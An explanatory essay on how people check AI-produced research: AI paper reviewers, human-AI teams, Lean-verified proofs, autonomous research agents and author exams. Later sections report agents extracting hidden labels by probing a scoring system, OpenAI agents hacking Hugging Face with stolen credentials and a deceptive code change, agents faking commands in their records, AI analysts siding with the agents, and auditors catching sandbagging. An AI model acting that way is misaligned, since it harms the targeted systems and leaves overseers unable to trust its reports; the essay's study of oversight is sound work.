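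The overseer must ensure that the AI cannot detect the change in some other way. During development, one system discovered a swap from an old file name hidden inside a compressed file. Passing the test shows only that the answer depends on the data. An AI will still pass if it makes the same mistake on both versions or faithfully follows a badly designed experiment.

### Testing AI reviewers on known errors

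Researchers can also test the reviewer instead of the answer. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed a reviewer for 1,000 economics papers, far too many to check by hand. AI had written the papers between January and April 2026 in a project they run at the University of Zurich. Each paper estimated the effect of a policy, such as a tax or a subsidy.

The researchers classified the errors that such papers can contain and measured AI reviewers' recall, the share of already known errors that a reviewer finds. On papers with one known error, recall was about 30% for the first reasoning models. By February 2026 the best reviewers found five in six errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

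An earlier benchmark, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), gave much worse results. It used 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and the models available then found about a fifth of them at best. AI has improved a great deal since, but the two tests also used different papers and kinds of error, so the gap does not measure progress alone. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built another benchmark to test whether models can also locate the error in a paper.

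Because the known errors serve as the answer key, the test omits any kind of error that nobody thought to include, and those may be the most important kinds in research on an open problem. Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error, as AI-written papers often do. Reviewers' confidence was poorly calibrated, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott could not use it to decide which papers a person should still read.

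In November 2026, The Economist reported that the two researchers had run an AI reviewer on all 1,000 papers. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes the article as saying that the reviewer found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. The Economist also had a research-checking firm use AI models and a human reviewer to examine 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals. One in ten had a grave error, though the two exercises are not directly comparable.

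These counts include any false alarms, because they cover everything the reviewers reported. A reviewer that always finds something wrong would also have reported errors in all 1,000 papers. To measure false alarms, researchers need either specialists to check the reported errors or papers known to have none. Such papers are harder to get, because someone would first have to establish that they contain no errors.

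## People and AI working together on open problems

People still have to sort out whatever an AI reviewer flags. They could instead work with the AI from the start and correct it as they go. But in experiments, a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

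Whether people and AI did better together depended largely on which of them was better at the task alone. In an experiment on spotting fake reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. The person in these pairs usually has the final say, so they need to recognize when the AI is wrong. Clark (2024) observes in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* that people who do badly at a task also supervise it badly.

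The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues fit this pattern. They did no better when shown GPT-4's answers than GPT-4 did alone. AI has improved a lot since then. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final say will now lower accuracy on more tasks than it did in 2023.

Vaccaro and colleagues found performance losses when human-AI teams chose between options and better results when they created something. MIT Sloan lists creating content among the most promising uses of such teams, though few of the 106 experiments tested it. Work on an open problem involves both kinds of task, so an AI might help a researcher come up with ideas but make the researcher worse at deciding which to accept.

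A person and an AI can also work separately and pool their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals with AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

Suppose a doctor and an AI are each wrong on 30% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 9% of cases, and when just one is wrong, their disagreement usually reveals that there is a problem. If they make the same errors, both are wrong on 30% of cases and no disagreement reveals it. An overseer can also look for disagreement on an open problem, but has to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. However, nobody can measure how often the two share an error on open problems,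 because that requires knowing the correct answers.

### A proof step found in half an hour

In September 2025, Aaronson and the mathematician Freek Witteveen were stuck on one step of a proof. Aaronson's *The QMA Singularity* (2025) describes how GPT-5 helped them past it.

QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. It contains the problems for which a quantum computer can check a "yes" answer, given a suitable quantum proof. The check has some chance of rejecting a valid proof. Earlier that year, Stacey Jeffery and Witteveen had found a way to make that chance doubly exponentially small, roughly 1 in 2^(2^*n*) for a problem of size *n*. Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to show that no method that treats the checking procedure as a black box could do better.

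They had reduced the question to a large matrix, E(θ), whose entries change with a number θ. A matrix of this kind has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, here between 0 and 1. They needed to show that the largest eigenvalue could not start near 0 and then stay absurdly close to 1 over a wide range of θ. The work went as follows:

1. Aaronson put the problem to GPT-5. After five minutes it gave a confident and plausible answer that he could tell was wrong.
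2. He explained how he knew. GPT-5 apologized and produced something better, and they repeated this a few times.
3. Within half an hour, GPT-5 suggested studying the function Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹], which is the sum of 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ.
4. Aaronson and Witteveen checked that this worked, without using AI.
5. After Aaronson published his account, a reader proposed using a determinant instead, which he thought would simplify the argument.

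The suggestion is much easier to check than to find. If the eigenvalues are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the sum is 1.25 + 2 + 10 = 13.25. If the largest is 0.999, the sum is 1,003.25. So the function is very large only when an eigenvalue is very close to 1. It is also a ratio of two polynomials of limited degree, and mathematicians already knew limits on how sharply such ratios can change.

Aaronson thought he and Witteveen could have solved this themselves in a week or two. GPT-5 saved them time, but only because Aaronson could see that its early answers were wrong. Willison (2025) quotes his verdict that AI can help "if you otherwise know what you're doing". This is also a single success, reported by a participant. A researcher who accepted the first plausible answer might never learn that it was wrong, and so would not report the failure.

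Mathematicians soon gave AI more of the work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April 2026, AI systems had in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with very little human help.

### What Lean settles about the Unique Games proof

On September 11, 2026, a friend texted Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, to ask whether he was close to settling it. Minzer thought the message was a joke. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts how rumors of an OpenAI proof then led three computer scientists to rush to release a milestone result of their own.

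A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable takes one of *k* values. Every constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and using the constraints to work out the rest.

The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a few constraints have to fail. For example, if *k* is large enough, it would be NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the constraints can hold from one in which at most 1% can. The same would be true however close the two figures are to 100% and 0%.

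OpenAI's proof was hard even for Moshkovitz to follow. In messages that Aaronson published, she complained that it cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what the paper proved about one of its main components, and Astra answered by combining claims from different parts of the text. She also found that the proof relies on a strange new code, and she still thinks a more natural proof may exist.

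Her difficulties don't cast doubt on the result, because the proof has a Lean version. A Lean file contains a formal statement, the definitions it relies on, and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel either accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained about ten earlier OpenAI results. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people wanted to prove.

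Two imaginary mistakes show why this matters:

- **Leaving out "exactly one".** Suppose the definition let a value of one variable permit several values of the other. The statement would then cover a broader family of puzzles, which theorists proved hard in the 1990s. Lean would correctly accept a proof of an old theorem.
- **Leaving out a time limit.** To show that a problem is NP-hard, mathematicians translate every problem in NP into it, and the translation has to be fast. With unlimited time, the translator could simply solve the original problem and write down an easy puzzle with the same answer. The formal statement would then be trivial.

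Nothing suggests that the Unique Games proof contains either mistake. But the kernel could not have detected either one, because every step of the proof would still be valid.

Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the proof. For the earlier results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader had to compare only twelve formal statements with their informal versions, instead of reading 249 pages. The reader also has to check the definitions behind each statement, but experts can do this without understanding the proof. So a person who could never have found the answer, and cannot follow its proof, can still have very good reasons to accept it.

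Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found the solutions in the existing literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know of those solutions. Lean would have accepted formal versions of the proofs even though they weren't new.

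Some results in the October 2026 release have no Lean version. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". A reader who can follow the argument has to check the results without a Lean version, as Harvey was trying to do for multiplication.

### Research without a proof checker

Most research questions have no formal statement to prove. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on two such questions. They gave an AI agent the research questions of two teams that had written papers but not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the teams' findings. Each team then graded the agent's paper on its question as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

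One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering with almost no help. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

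Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on detecting changed data, objected to its main conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The French students who wrote "impossible" on their poster after one unfinished equation made the same kind of mistake. Nguyen had his own answer to compare with the agent's, but he could see without it that the conclusion did not follow.

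Both agents gave up on ideas too early. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither judged its paper good enough to accept.

The agents could send drafts to another AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and to three outside reviewing tools. The AI reviews included many of the objections the researchers later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

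Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The result therefore does not show that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it. UQ's validators are similarly hard to assess, because almost all the answers they screened were wrong.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result.

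Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by the agents to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when their own experiments contradicted them. Another agent might be less honest and, for example, exaggerate how well a training method it had invented worked. Anyone who could measure the method's performance would discover the exaggeration, but a reader with only the write-up might believe the claim.

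### When a score replaces the reader

AI agents did far better on a research problem with a numerical score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents at Anthropic work on how to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker, less accurate one, a problem closely related to scalable oversight.

Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three quarters of the gap, so it scores 0.75.

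Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. They could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

The agents were not given the correct labels, but they found ways around this that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could ignore the weak model altogether. On programming questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction, resubmitting the set, and seeing which version scored higher.

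Wen and colleagues therefore took two methods that the agents had developed on conversations and tried them on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. In Anthropic's own training system, one of the best methods improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they had not adapted the method well enough.

A new dataset is a good check because an agent can't have fitted its method to data it has never seen. But this check works only for research that someone can score. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they did that badly.

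### Testing whether authors understand their work

When a person submits work that an AI may have written, an institution can test whether the person understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

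*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) presents an exam for the same purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol reads a paper and a description of what the author contributed, writes questions, and grades the answers. Some questions ask why the authors made a choice that the paper does not explain. Others ask for background knowledge or for a realistic situation in which the method would fail. The exam also includes multiple-choice questions about details.

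The researchers tried the exam on 31 people, mostly doctoral students. Each answered eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before, with 15 minutes for each set. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen score on someone's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper 90% of the time. Without the multiple-choice questions, which people could answer by searching the text, the figure rose to 93%.

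One participant asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored only 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper in their area, close to the 53.1 they got on their own paper. Average scores did not differ significantly between people whose unfamiliar paper was in their field and people whose unfamiliar paper was outside it. But each group had only about 15 people, so expertise could still matter a lot.

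About one in five real authors would fail the exam. If 1,000 real authors and 50 people who did not understand their papers took it, about 200 real authors would fail. Even if all 50 of the others failed too, four out of five people who failed would be real authors. Payan and colleagues therefore say that a failure should not by itself count as a violation.

Some of the low scores were deserved. One participant admitted not fully understanding statistics that a mentor had helped with. Others blamed the grading, including one who objected to losing marks for explaining something they had invented. Another participant suspected that the unfamiliar paper had serious flaws, but began to doubt their own understanding of the field after scoring 8.4 on it. Such doubt is bad for oversight, because the overseer may have correctly spotted an AI's mistake.

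Passing an exam on a piece of work does not show that the work is correct, or even that the author checked it. Payan and colleagues say they measure the capacity to verify. By contrast, the proof checker Lean verified the Unique Games proof before anyone could have passed an exam on it. Where no proof checker exists, someone's understanding is usually the best protection available, so it is worth testing.

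### Checking an analysis that AI carried out

Sometimes there is too much material for anyone to read. In the summer of 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to hack the AI company Hugging Face. Three investigators had six days on site to study about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

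They checked its work in several ways:

- **Reading excerpts.** The investigators read selected passages themselves, but these were hard to interpret without the surrounding context. The AI's own reports ran to well over a thousand pages.
- **Comparing with a few known values.** The records did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators used them to test the method.
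- **Tracing a random sample.** To find out how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
- **Asking for a second opinion.** One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI's summary did not make clear how deceptive this was. A second AI analyst then suggested that the summary had made the behavior sound too alarming.

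The 20 exact times served as a small answer key, and the random sample let the investigators estimate a total without reading everything. With a sample of 100 messages, an estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about six points. Neither check could show whether the AI had described an agent's motives fairly. The second opinion was supposed to help with that, but both analysts were copies of the same model and seem to have shared a tendency to take the agents' side.

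Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The records were not entirely reliable either. Physics students sometimes adjusted their results to fit a formula, and in about 7% of these records, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run. METR expects other errors remain, but it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

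In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on records that people had already labeled. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of innocent records, the best auditors caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

That is less useful than it sounds when misbehavior is rare. If 100 of 10,000 records contain sandbagging, the auditor flags 80 of them along with 495 innocent ones, so only about one flag in seven is right. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are better at estimating how common misbehavior is than at catching every case. In this example the auditor flags 5.75% of all records. If *f* is the share of innocent records it flags and *r* the share of guilty ones, then

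true rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 1%

This recovers the right rate without identifying which records contain misbehavior. But *f* and *r* come from records that people labeled, and they may be wrong for agents that misbehave in ways those people never saw. When misbehavior is this rare, a small error matters. If the auditor actually flags 5.5% of the records without misbehavior, the same calculation gives about 1.7% instead of 1%.
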